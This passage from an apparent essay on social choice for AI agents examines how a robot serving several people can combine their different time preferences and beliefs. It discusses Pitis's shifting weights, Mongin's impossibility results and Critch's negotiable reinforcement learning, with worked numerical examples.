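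Under the new weights, the agent ranks all later plans as it did on the first day. Economists call this a first-period dictatorship, and Pitis says it is more or less what dynamic consistency means. In the work-and-play example, Alice's weight relative to Bob's grows by a factor of 1.8 every day, so after ten days her weight is 357 times his. Bob gets one day of play and then none, although his desire to play is as strong on the hundredth morning as on the first.

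The most patient person also comes to dominate in economic models. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) surveys models in which people consume separately. In a Pareto-optimal plan, less patient people consume more at first, but their consumption then falls towards zero. Pakhnin says informally that they eventually starve. Even a small difference in patience has this effect. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94 and equal initial weights, the more patient person has about 3 times the other's weight after 100 steps and 39,000 times after 1,000.

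A designer might try to avoid the first-period dictatorship by treating each day's agent as a separate generation and adding up the generations' values. Pitis points out that strong Pareto requires every generation to have a positive weight, and that infinitely many positive weights can have a finite sum only if they approach zero. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first ten generations have 99.9% of the total weight and so decide almost everything.

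Averaging over all days treats the generations equally, but it ignores any finite number of them. In the work-and-play example, the best stationary policy is to work forever, which is worth 3.00 to every day's agent. Playing only on the first day would raise that day's agent to 3.20 and leave every later agent at 3.00. Pitis concludes that this kind of averaging violates the Pareto principle, since the extra day of play "hurts no one". That is true of the agents on different days, each of which maximises a sum, but Alice loses 0.3.

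### Resetting the weights

Pitis proposes two compromises that give up a little dynamic consistency. Both rely on the first day's agent hardly caring about the distant future. To this agent, one day of play followed by thirty days of work is already worth 3.09, which is more than working forever, whatever happens after those thirty days.

Under N-step commitment, the agent resets all the $y_i$ to 1 every $N$ steps. In the work-and-play example, it then plays once every $N$ days. To the first day's agent, this is worth 3.04 if $N$ is 10 and 3.19 if $N$ is 30, compared with 3.20 for the best plan. Dynamic consistency holds between resets but fails at each reset, because the earlier plan was to keep working.

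Historical discounting spreads the correction over time. If $w_i$ is the weight that person $i$ would get in a fresh start, the agent updates its current weight $y_i$ to

$$\eta\,y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}+(1-\eta)\,w_i,$$

where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. If $\eta=1$, this is the original rule. If $\eta=0$, the agent starts afresh every day and plays forever.

With $\eta=0.95$ and $\gamma_\Sigma=0.9$, Alice's weight stays at 1, while Bob's falls to 0.58 after one day and levels off at about 0.11. The agent plays only if Bob's weight is above 0.6, so it plays once and then works. Because Bob's weight never approaches zero, his preferences can still prevail when a later choice matters much more to him than to Alice. The agent maximises a weighted sum every day, so each day's ranking satisfies the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference. The rule violates dynamic consistency slightly at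 every step, rather than completely at regular intervals as N-step commitment does.

Pitis also considers what happens if preferences change. Over the first ten days, the desire to play gives way to a desire for occasional play. The new preference has a discount factor of 0.9, and it rewards a day of play with 0.5 only if the agent has not played on the previous nine days. The last column gives the value to the first day's agent:

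| $\eta$ | Best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 days, then once every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 days, then once every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 days, then play every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

Setting $\eta=0.98$ rather than $\eta=1$ looks worthwhile, because the first day's agent loses only 0.002 and the new preference takes effect after 50 days instead of never.

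However, the formula adds old weights to new ones, so their relative scale now matters, and $\gamma_\Sigma$ sets that scale. Suppose preferences don't change and $\eta=0.63$. The agent plays for three days and then works if $\gamma_\Sigma=0.9$, but plays forever if $\gamma_\Sigma=1$. A designer who uses historical discounting therefore has to answer the question that Pitis left open.

### The same rule in economics

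Economists had already found the rule for changing the weights. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, derive it for consumption streams in reply to Jackson and Yariv, who had concluded that every non-dictatorial way of respecting unanimity is time-inconsistent. Millner and Heal let society maximise a weighted sum of people's discounted utilities at each date $\tau$. If at least two people with different discount factors always have positive weight, society is time-consistent exactly when

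$$w_i(\tau)=\frac{w_i(0)\,\gamma_i^{\tau}}{\sum_jw_j(0)\,\gamma_j^{\tau}},$$

and time-invariant exactly when the weights never change. For Alice and Bob, the formula gives 0.64 and 0.36 after one day, as in the second row of the table of discount factors above.

Jackson and Yariv's theorem therefore proves that society can't be stationary, which means that delaying two streams equally may reverse its ranking of them. Time inconsistency follows only if society must also be time-invariant. Millner and Heal make the same objection to the laboratory experiment, in which people chose once between fixed streams. To test time consistency, the researchers would have had to ask participants to choose again between what remained after the first period. This objection seems right, so the experiment is strong evidence against stationarity but provides little evidence about whether people would abandon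 their plans.

Pitis, like Millner and Heal, thus escapes the impossibility by dropping the requirement that the aggregate ranking not depend on the date or the past. Millner and Heal call this requirement time invariance, and in Pitis's framework it is the assumption of Markov preference, applied to the aggregate. Millner and Heal's weights depend only on the date, while Pitis's can also depend on what the agent did.

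We can't tell from Alice's and Bob's own choices whether the weights should change. Millner and Heal prove that changing the weights is equivalent to keeping them fixed and counting everyone's utility from the first day. But Alice would make the same choices whether she counted from the first day or from today, because counting from the first day only adds a constant for past utility and multiplies all future utility by the same positive number. The starting date matters only when we add her utility to Bob's.

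To argue for time consistency, Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner gives each twin half. Ten years later, impatient Ada has spent far more of her share than patient Bertha. A time-invariant planner ignores the past, so it gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada, which most people would find unfair to Bertha.

Millner and Heal find time invariance more plausible as a description of successive groups of people. If a country discovers oil, each generation will probably decide how much to extract according to its own views, whatever its ancestors planned. Pitis's objection to first-period dictatorship, that people shouldn't be stuck with their ancestors' preferences, also fits successive generations better than it fits one couple with one robot.

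Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, are less comfortable with changing weights even for a fixed group. In their example, one person is patient and the other cares only about today. A Pareto-efficient plan gives both something on the first day and the impatient person nothing after that. They doubt that a planner could stick to this plan. They also object that time consistency becomes trivial if the ranking may vary with the date, since society can choose any ranking on the first day and commit to it.

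The twins' inheritance gives them a natural starting date, and the equal split seems fair on that date. The robot's starting date is just the day someone switched it on. If Alice and Bob had bought it a month later, Bob would have had his day of play a month later. Measured on the first day, the best plan gives Alice 90% of her maximum and Bob only half of his. The argument that Bob has already had his share is therefore weaker than the argument about Ada.

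An agent can also keep its weights fixed and take its future changes of mind into account. Pakhnin describes such a "sophisticated" planner, who chooses the best plan among those that later planners will follow. This doesn't help in the work-and-play example if later planners ignore the past. Each day's agent gains 0.2 by playing instead of working, whatever the others do, so the sophisticated agent plays forever too. The difficulty also arises in corporate finance. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) considers a firm whose shareholders have different discount rates, and notes that choosing dividends on their behalf is time-inconsistent even if the planner takes a simple weighted average.

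### Weakening the Pareto condition

Society can be both time-consistent and time-invariant if it doesn't have to respect every unanimous preference. Billot and Qu, in *Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency*, defend this with the example of a couple deciding whether to have a child. One partner has a discount factor of 0.99, enjoys babies and worries about grown-up children. The other has a discount factor of 0.1 and feels the opposite way. With equal weights for the partners, their utilities compared with having no child are:

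| Partner | First period | Second period | Total with own discount factor | Total with the other's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1.96 | −2 | −0.02 | 1.76 |
| Impatient | −1.9 | 18 | −0.1 | 15.92 |

Two partners may both prefer not to have a child, even though each would change their mind if they had the other's discount factor. Billot and Qu call such agreement spurious. Under their impartial Pareto condition, society has to follow a unanimous preference only if everyone would keep it after adopting any other person's discount factor.

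This condition lets society average people's utilities and, separately, their discount functions. But the average of several discount functions is usually still present-biased. Billot and Qu therefore apply the condition only to streams that differ in two periods, and add stationarity. Society then has a constant discount factor that is a weighted average of people's own. In *Stationary altruism and time consistency* (2025), they find that a time-consistent society can avoid dictatorship only with this restriction to two periods. If the condition also covers streams that differ in more periods, society's impatience decreases over time.

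Hayashi and Lombardi apply a similar condition to streams of any length and require society to have a constant discount factor. Society can still average people's utilities, but it must adopt the discount factor of one of its members. If it also treats everyone alike and responds continuously to their preferences, that factor must be a generalised median of the members' factors, such as the median itself, the highest or the lowest.

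Their justification is that education and social circumstances shape how patient people are, so nobody is fully responsible for their discount factor. Pitis mentions a related possibility, that if there were an "objective" discount factor, imposing it on everyone would remove the impossibility. Both ideas involve overruling how Bob values his own future, which seems easier to defend when setting climate policy than when planning a couple's evenings.

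Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, weaken the condition so that society must follow a preference only if every person in every generation shares it. Suppose that every generation has a discount factor of 0.5 and that society adds up the generations' values using positive weights. If the first generation has a weight of 1, society's weight on second-period utility is 0.5 plus the second generation's own weight, so society must be more patient than its members. Weights of 1, 0.2, 0.14 and so on, with each weight after the second 0.7 times the one before, give society a discount factor of 0.7. A factor of 0.4 would require a negative weight for the second generation.

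If people's utility functions are also different enough, society has to be more patient than all of them. For Alice and Bob, this means a discount factor above 0.9. Feng and Ke prove that this holds in general when no person's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' and the time horizon is long enough. If everyone has the same utility function, society only has to be more patient than the least patient person.

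*Restricted Dominant Unanimity and Social Discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Qu, 2024) proposes several more conditions of this kind. Each allows a different range of social discount factors without making anyone a dictator, and the ranges depend on how people discount a single period.

These results are useful for a government that needs one discount rate for long-term projects, but less useful for the work-and-play agent. With a single constant discount factor and only one state, the agent will either always work or always play. If it gives Alice's and Bob's utilities equal weight, it always plays, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. Its choices are now consistent, but the outcome is the same as if it procrastinated forever.

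### Separate discount factors in reinforcement learning

A model can include a discount factor for each objective without combining the objectives consistently. In *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) train language models to answer questions accurately with few calls to tools such as search engines. They define separate discount factors for accuracy and efficiency. But the agent receives both rewards at the end of a task, and the training method combines them using a weight vector without discounting, so the two factors have no effect.

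Li and colleagues adjust the combined reward during training according to how much a result improves on the best trade-offs found so far, whereas Pitis's weights change with what the agent has done within a task. If the rewards arrived at different times and the discount factors differed, a fixed weight vector would cause the same inconsistency as in the work-and-play example.

The algorithm of Bahmani and colleagues combines objectives consistently. When each person's discount factor is constant, keeping to the algorithm's original plan amounts to using Pitis's changing weights, so the first day's preferences also determine everything that follows.

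## When people disagree about probabilities

People's weights can shift over time because people discount the future differently. The weights can also shift in response to evidence if people disagree about how likely events are. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't allow such disagreement, because its lotteries have known probabilities. Pitis notes that the theorem implicitly assumes that everyone, including whoever aggregates the preferences, accepts the same "objective" probabilities.

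Suppose a robot has one prize to give to either Ann or Bob. The prize is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Before handing it over, the robot will toss an odd-looking coin. Ann thinks the coin has a 90% chance of landing heads, and Bob thinks it has a 10% chance. There is also a lottery that both consider fair.

| Plan | Ann expects | Bob expects | Sum of utilities, with one probability $q$ of heads |
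|---|---|---|---|
| Ann wins on heads, Bob on tails | 0.9 | 0.9 | $q+(1-q)=1$ |
| Fair lottery between them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bob wins on heads, Ann on tails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Ann and Bob rank the three plans in the same order. But if the robot gives them equal weights and has a single belief about the coin, it is indifferent between the plans, which violates strong Pareto. This is true whatever the robot believes, because exactly one person gets the prize under every plan, however the coin lands.

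### No single belief will do

Unequal weights can fix this comparison. With weights of 2 for Ann and 1 for Bob and a 90% belief in heads, the first plan scores 1.9 and the fair lottery 1.5. But suppose Ann can't win under either option. She is then indifferent, while Bob prefers winning on tails to having a 50% chance in a fair lottery. The robot gives tails only a 10% chance, so it chooses the lottery and violates strong Pareto again.

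Every other choice fails too. Ann is indifferent between winning on heads and winning with an agreed chance of 90%. If Bob gets nothing either way, he is also indifferent, so by Pareto indifference the robot must be as well:

$$q\,w_A=0.9\,w_A.$$

The same comparison for Bob gives $q\,w_B=0.1\,w_B$. If neither weight is zero, $q$ must be both 0.9 and 0.1. Different discount factors led to the same kind of contradiction.

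Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, proved a general version for subjective expected utility, the theory that Leonard Savage axiomatised in 1954. In this theory, each person has their own probabilities for events as well as utilities for outcomes. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, gives a version that also includes lotteries with agreed probabilities, like the one in the example. Society must have a single set of probabilities and a single utility function too. The results depend on how much people differ:

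| No person's ... is a weighted sum of the others' | Under Pareto indifference | Under strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| probabilities | Society has one person's utilities, possibly reversed | Possible only if everyone has the same utilities, up to rescaling or reversal |
| utility function (plus a constant) | Society has one person's probabilities | Possible only if everyone has the same probabilities |

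If people differ in both probabilities and utilities, the only group rankings that satisfy Pareto indifference are one person's ranking or its exact reverse. No group ranking satisfies strong Pareto, not even a dictatorship, because strong Pareto rules out giving anyone a weight of zero. For two people, any difference in probabilities satisfies the condition in the first row. In larger groups, exceptions are possible when some people's probabilities or utilities are weighted sums of the others'.

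Society can still use a weighted sum if it doesn't need a single belief. The robot can compute Ann's expected utility with her probabilities and Bob's with his, and add the results. The first plan then scores 1.8 and the fair lottery 1, so the first plan ranks higher, as Pareto requires. This ranking satisfies the vNM axioms, so Harsanyi's conclusion still holds for it. But the utility of an outcome now depends on the event in which it occurs. A prize for Ann counts for 0.9 if the coin lands heads and 0.1 if it lands tails, and the reverse holds for Bob's.

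Mongin does not accept this as a solution, because it leaves no way to tell what society believes. A 50% belief in heads with larger differences in weight would produce the same scores, as would many other combinations. Mongin also tries a theory in which utilities may depend on events but hypothetical choices still determine people's probabilities. Similar impossibility results hold there, at least for groups of events in which people's utilities differ enough.

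### Agreement for opposite reasons

Most writers have preferred to weaken the Pareto condition. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives a reason that does not depend on the impossibility theorem. In its example, the citizens of a poor country all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some expect the bridge to bring in foreign goods and people that will end the old way of life, which they would welcome. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without changing much. This second group would oppose the bridge if it shared the first group's expectations.

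Mongin calls it spurious unanimity when people share a preference but hold it for conflicting reasons. He argues that the citizens' preference alone gives an outside observer no reason to build the bridge, and that their reasons conflict. The coin plan is a pure case. Ann likes it because she expects heads, and Bob likes it because he expects tails.

Small disagreements can produce such cases. Suppose Ann gives heads a 60% chance and Bob gives it 55%. They also agree that a wheel has an 88% chance of stopping on red, whatever the coin does. Ann wins if the coin lands heads and the wheel stops on red, and Bob wins otherwise. Ann thinks her chance of winning is 52.8%. Bob thinks it is 48.4%, which leaves him 51.6%, so both prefer this bet to a fair lottery. Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, any difference in probabilities produces infinitely many cases like this, as long as people disagree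 about which of two outcomes is better.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, therefore restrict the Pareto condition to choices whose outcomes depend only on events to which everyone gives the same probability. They prove that society's utility is then a weighted sum of people's utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities. In the example, equal weights on Ann's and Bob's utilities and probabilities give the robot a 50% belief in heads and make it indifferent between the three plans. This no longer violates any condition, because the restricted Pareto condition does not apply when Ann and Bob disagree about the coin.

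Another test allows people's beliefs to differ as long as their shared preference doesn't depend on the difference. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) requires that there be a single belief that would justify everyone's preference if they all held it. The coin plan fails because Ann needs heads to be more likely than tails and Bob needs the opposite. But suppose both would win a prize on heads, and both prefer this to a sure utility of 0.5. If Ann gives heads a 90% chance and Bob gives it 60%, this plan passes, because a shared belief of 70% would justify both preferences.

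Averaging beliefs has its own problem, because it is reasonable only when people have already learned what they can from one another. Mongin illustrates this with an urn in which 1% of the balls are white. Ann and Bob each draw a ball, put it back and tell nobody its colour. An observer asks each of them separately how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Both answer 1%. Anyone who had drawn a black ball would have answered 99%, so the observer can infer that both drew white. The total is therefore two, which is even, but the average of their answers is 1%. If Ann and Bob had heard each other's answers, they would have reached the same conclusion as the observer.

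### When beliefs are vague

The impossibility can disappear when people are unsure of the probabilities. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) studied people who each have a set of plausible probabilities and prefer one option to another only if every probability in the set supports it. With such preferences, everyone can have a positive weight under the full Pareto condition as long as their sets overlap. For example, the sets overlap if Ann considers any chance of heads from 40% to 60% plausible and Bob considers any chance from 50% to 70% plausible.

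Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that overlap is not enough if people find some probabilities more plausible than others. A function $c$ describes each person's beliefs. It is 0 for the most plausible probabilities and larger for less plausible ones. The person finds option $f$ at least as good as option $g$ if, for every probability distribution $p$,

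$$\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]+c(p)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_p[u(g)].$$

An implausible distribution can therefore block a preference for $f$ only if $g$ is much better under it.

Nakamura assumes independent prospects, so some pairs of outcomes matter only to Ann and others only to Bob. If society must find $f$ at least as good as $g$ whenever everyone does, its utility is a weighted sum with nonnegative weights $\alpha_i$, and its own function $c_0$ must satisfy

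$$c_0(p)\ \ge\ \alpha_i\,c_i(p)\quad\text{for every person } i.$$

This is because, when options differ only in what Ann gets, the robot has to accept any that Ann accepts. So it can't take a distribution more seriously than she does, after allowing for her weight. The same applies to Bob.

Suppose Ann finds a 51% chance of heads most plausible and Bob finds 49% most plausible, but both take everything from 40% to 60% fairly seriously. If both have positive weights, $c_0$ is above 0 everywhere: at 51% because of Bob, at 49% because of Ann, and elsewhere because of both. But $c_0$ must be 0 somewhere, or the robot would count an option as at least as good as one that is certain to be slightly better. So one of them must have a weight of zero.

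This result is severe, since two people rarely have exactly the same best guess. But preferences of this kind can be intransitive. Nakamura accepts that using them for society is controversial, but defends them as a way to represent degrees of plausibility. If everyone's preferences are transitive, the model reduces to the one with plain sets, and overlap is enough again.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) combines vague beliefs with a restricted Pareto condition, which applies only to options whose outcomes everyone ranks alike. Society's set of plausible probability distributions must then include every distribution that all individuals find plausible. If Ann and Bob both find a probability of 50% plausible, the robot must treat it as plausible too.

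### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps the Pareto condition for whole plans but drops the requirement of a single belief. An agent acts for two people in a partially observable MDP, where it receives observations but may not see the state. Each person has their own utility function and their own probabilities for how the state changes and what the agent will observe. The two people choose the agent's policy together before it starts acting. Critch calls a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for both.

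The first step is familiar. The agent can choose at random between policies at the start, so the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex set. A policy is on the outer edge of this set, where no other policy is better for both people, exactly when it maximises

$$w_A\,\mathbb{E}_A[U_A]+w_B\,\mathbb{E}_B[U_B]$$

for some nonnegative weights that are not both zero. The subscript on each expectation means that it uses that person's own probabilities.

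Next, split each expectation according to what the agent observes first. Let $P_A(o)$ and $P_B(o)$ be the probabilities that Ann and Bob gave to observation $o$. The sum becomes

$$\sum_o\Big(w_AP_A(o)\,\mathbb{E}_A[U_A\mid o]+w_BP_B(o)\,\mathbb{E}_B[U_B\mid o]\Big).$$

The agent can respond differently to each observation, so the best policy maximises each term of this sum separately. After observing $o$, the agent acts as if Ann's weight were $w_AP_A(o)$ and Bob's were $w_BP_B(o)$. Repeating this step for later observations gives Critch's theorem. At every point, a person's weight is their initial weight multiplied by the probability they gave to everything the agent has observed, given the actions it took. Conditioning on the actions keeps the agent's own choices from counting as evidence for either person's beliefs.

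In the coin example, suppose both weights start at 0.5. If the coin lands heads, Ann's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The ratio is 9 to 1, so Ann gets the prize. If the coin lands tails, the ratio is 1 to 9. These updated weights are the event-dependent weights in the sum that Mongin found unsatisfying.

Suppose the robot tosses the coin repeatedly and neither person changes their mind about it. The ratio is 81 to 1 after two heads, but back to 1 to 1 after one head and one tail. If the people instead have different constant discount factors, the ratio always moves towards the more patient person. In both cases, the robot needs to store only one running number for each person.

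Being less certain limits how much relative weight a person can lose. If Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that Ann is right about the coin, he gives every sequence of tosses at least a tenth of the probability that she gives it, so her weight relative to his can grow at most tenfold. If they agree completely, both weights always shrink by the same factor, and Critch recovers Harsanyi's fixed weights as a special case.

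### Why fixed weights fail

With only one prize to give, a robot with fixed equal weights is indifferent after the toss about who gets it, so it could still carry out the coin plan by breaking ties the right way. Critch rules this out with an example in which the robot can either give a cake to one person or divide it. A whole cake is worth 30 to whoever gets it, and half is worth 20. Ann is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

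| Policy | Ann expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Ann if red, to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |

Before seeing the cake, a robot that weights Ann and Bob equally and uses each person's own beliefs prefers the bet, by 54 to 40. If it keeps the weights equal after seeing that the cake is red, splitting is worth 40 and giving everything to Ann is worth 30, so it splits the cake. It has abandoned its plan, much as the agent that adds up work and play afresh each day does. The robot gives either person the whole cake only if that person has at least two thirds of the total weight. Ann and Bob can't both have that much, so no fixed weights give both of them an expected utility of 27.

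Updating the weights on the evidence doesn't always lead to a bet. If Ann were only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the weights after seeing red would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still split the cake. Beforehand, Ann and Bob would each value the bet at only 18.

Critch also describes the agent as if it were uncertain which of two worlds it was in, one where Ann is right about the facts and has the correct utility function, or one where Bob is and does. A standard planning algorithm can then find the policy, using the initial weights as the probabilities of the two worlds. Critch calls this interpretation a bit unnatural, because being right about a cake's colour doesn't make someone's goals correct.

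### An agent that changes its goal

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) restate the theorem and try it in a small simulation. An agent crosses a grid that represents a frozen lake. One person wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes it has a 20% chance of slipping to a neighbouring square on each move.

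In the first test, moves never fail. The agent heads for goal 2 at first, but after eight successful moves it turns towards goal 1. The person who expected slips gave those eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, while the other person gave them 100%, so the ratio of their weights changed by a factor of about 6. In the second test, the lake is slippery and the first move fails. The weight of the person who thought this impossible immediately drops to zero, and the agent goes to goal 2.

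Desai and colleagues also asked whether the losing person would want to stop cooperating. At each point, they estimated the reward that person would expect by running 100 simulations of the rest of the journey under that person's beliefs. In the first test, the person who wanted goal 2 kept expecting a high reward until the agent turned, and then the estimate fell sharply. In the second test, the loser's estimate collapsed after the first slip.

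The simulation illustrates the theorem but isn't evidence that people would accept such an agent. The researchers programmed both sets of beliefs, and neither simulated person ever doubted their own model. In the published reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, one reviewer objected that people often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair to them. The reviewer also objected that people may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough.

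### Honouring the bet or using better information

The argument for shifting weights is that both people would accept them in advance. If the robot splits the cake instead, Ann and Bob each give up 7 units of expected utility by their own estimates. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) compare the robot to someone who holds the stakes when two people bet $100 on the year of Michael Jackson's birth. They also consider two countries that may build rival AI systems if they can't agree on a shared one. An arrangement that looks better to both countries could prevent a race.

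Ann's and Bob's expected utilities of 27 can't both be accurate, because the bet always produces a total utility of 30, which is less than the 40 from splitting the cake. Their agreement is spurious in Mongin's sense, and the restricted Pareto condition would let the robot ignore it. The bet also gives control to whoever predicted the observations better, even if those observations have nothing to do with what either person wants. People are free to bet on a cake's colour, but a Pareto-optimal robot would settle such bets without being asked.

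Pitis objects that the result is socially suboptimal when the agent has better information than the people it serves. Suppose the robot knows that red and green are equally likely. The bet is then worth 15 to each person, 5 less than splitting the cake. Splitting is better for both whenever the true chance of red is between one third and two thirds. Pitis concludes that designers should try to get people to agree on probabilities. If the robot can persuade Ann and Bob that the chance of red is 50%, they will no longer want the bet, and fixed weights will work.

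Critch's theorem already assumes that Ann and Bob know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. This partly answers the objection, since they must have had some discussion first. But the robot may know something that neither of them knew, or they may not trust the robot. It must also interpret anything it observes later using each person's own model. If Bob is certain that the robot's thermometer is broken, the robot must ignore the thermometer's readings when judging what is good for Bob.

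The rule also gives people a reason to lie. Suppose Bob agrees with Ann that the cake has a 90% chance of being red, but says 75%. If the cake is red, Ann's weight is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.75, and the robot splits it. If it is green, their weights are 0.1 and 0.25, and Bob gets the whole cake. By his true beliefs, he expects 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21, instead of the 20 he would expect if he reported honestly. Critch lists honest reporting as an open problem.

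Critch and Russell add that people must still be willing to uphold the contract once the bets have been settled. A couple can't easily hold each other to such a contract for years. A designer responsible for both partners' welfare also has good reason to share information, pool their beliefs and keep the weights fixed. The case for shifting weights is stronger when the parties can walk away before the agent exists but not afterwards.
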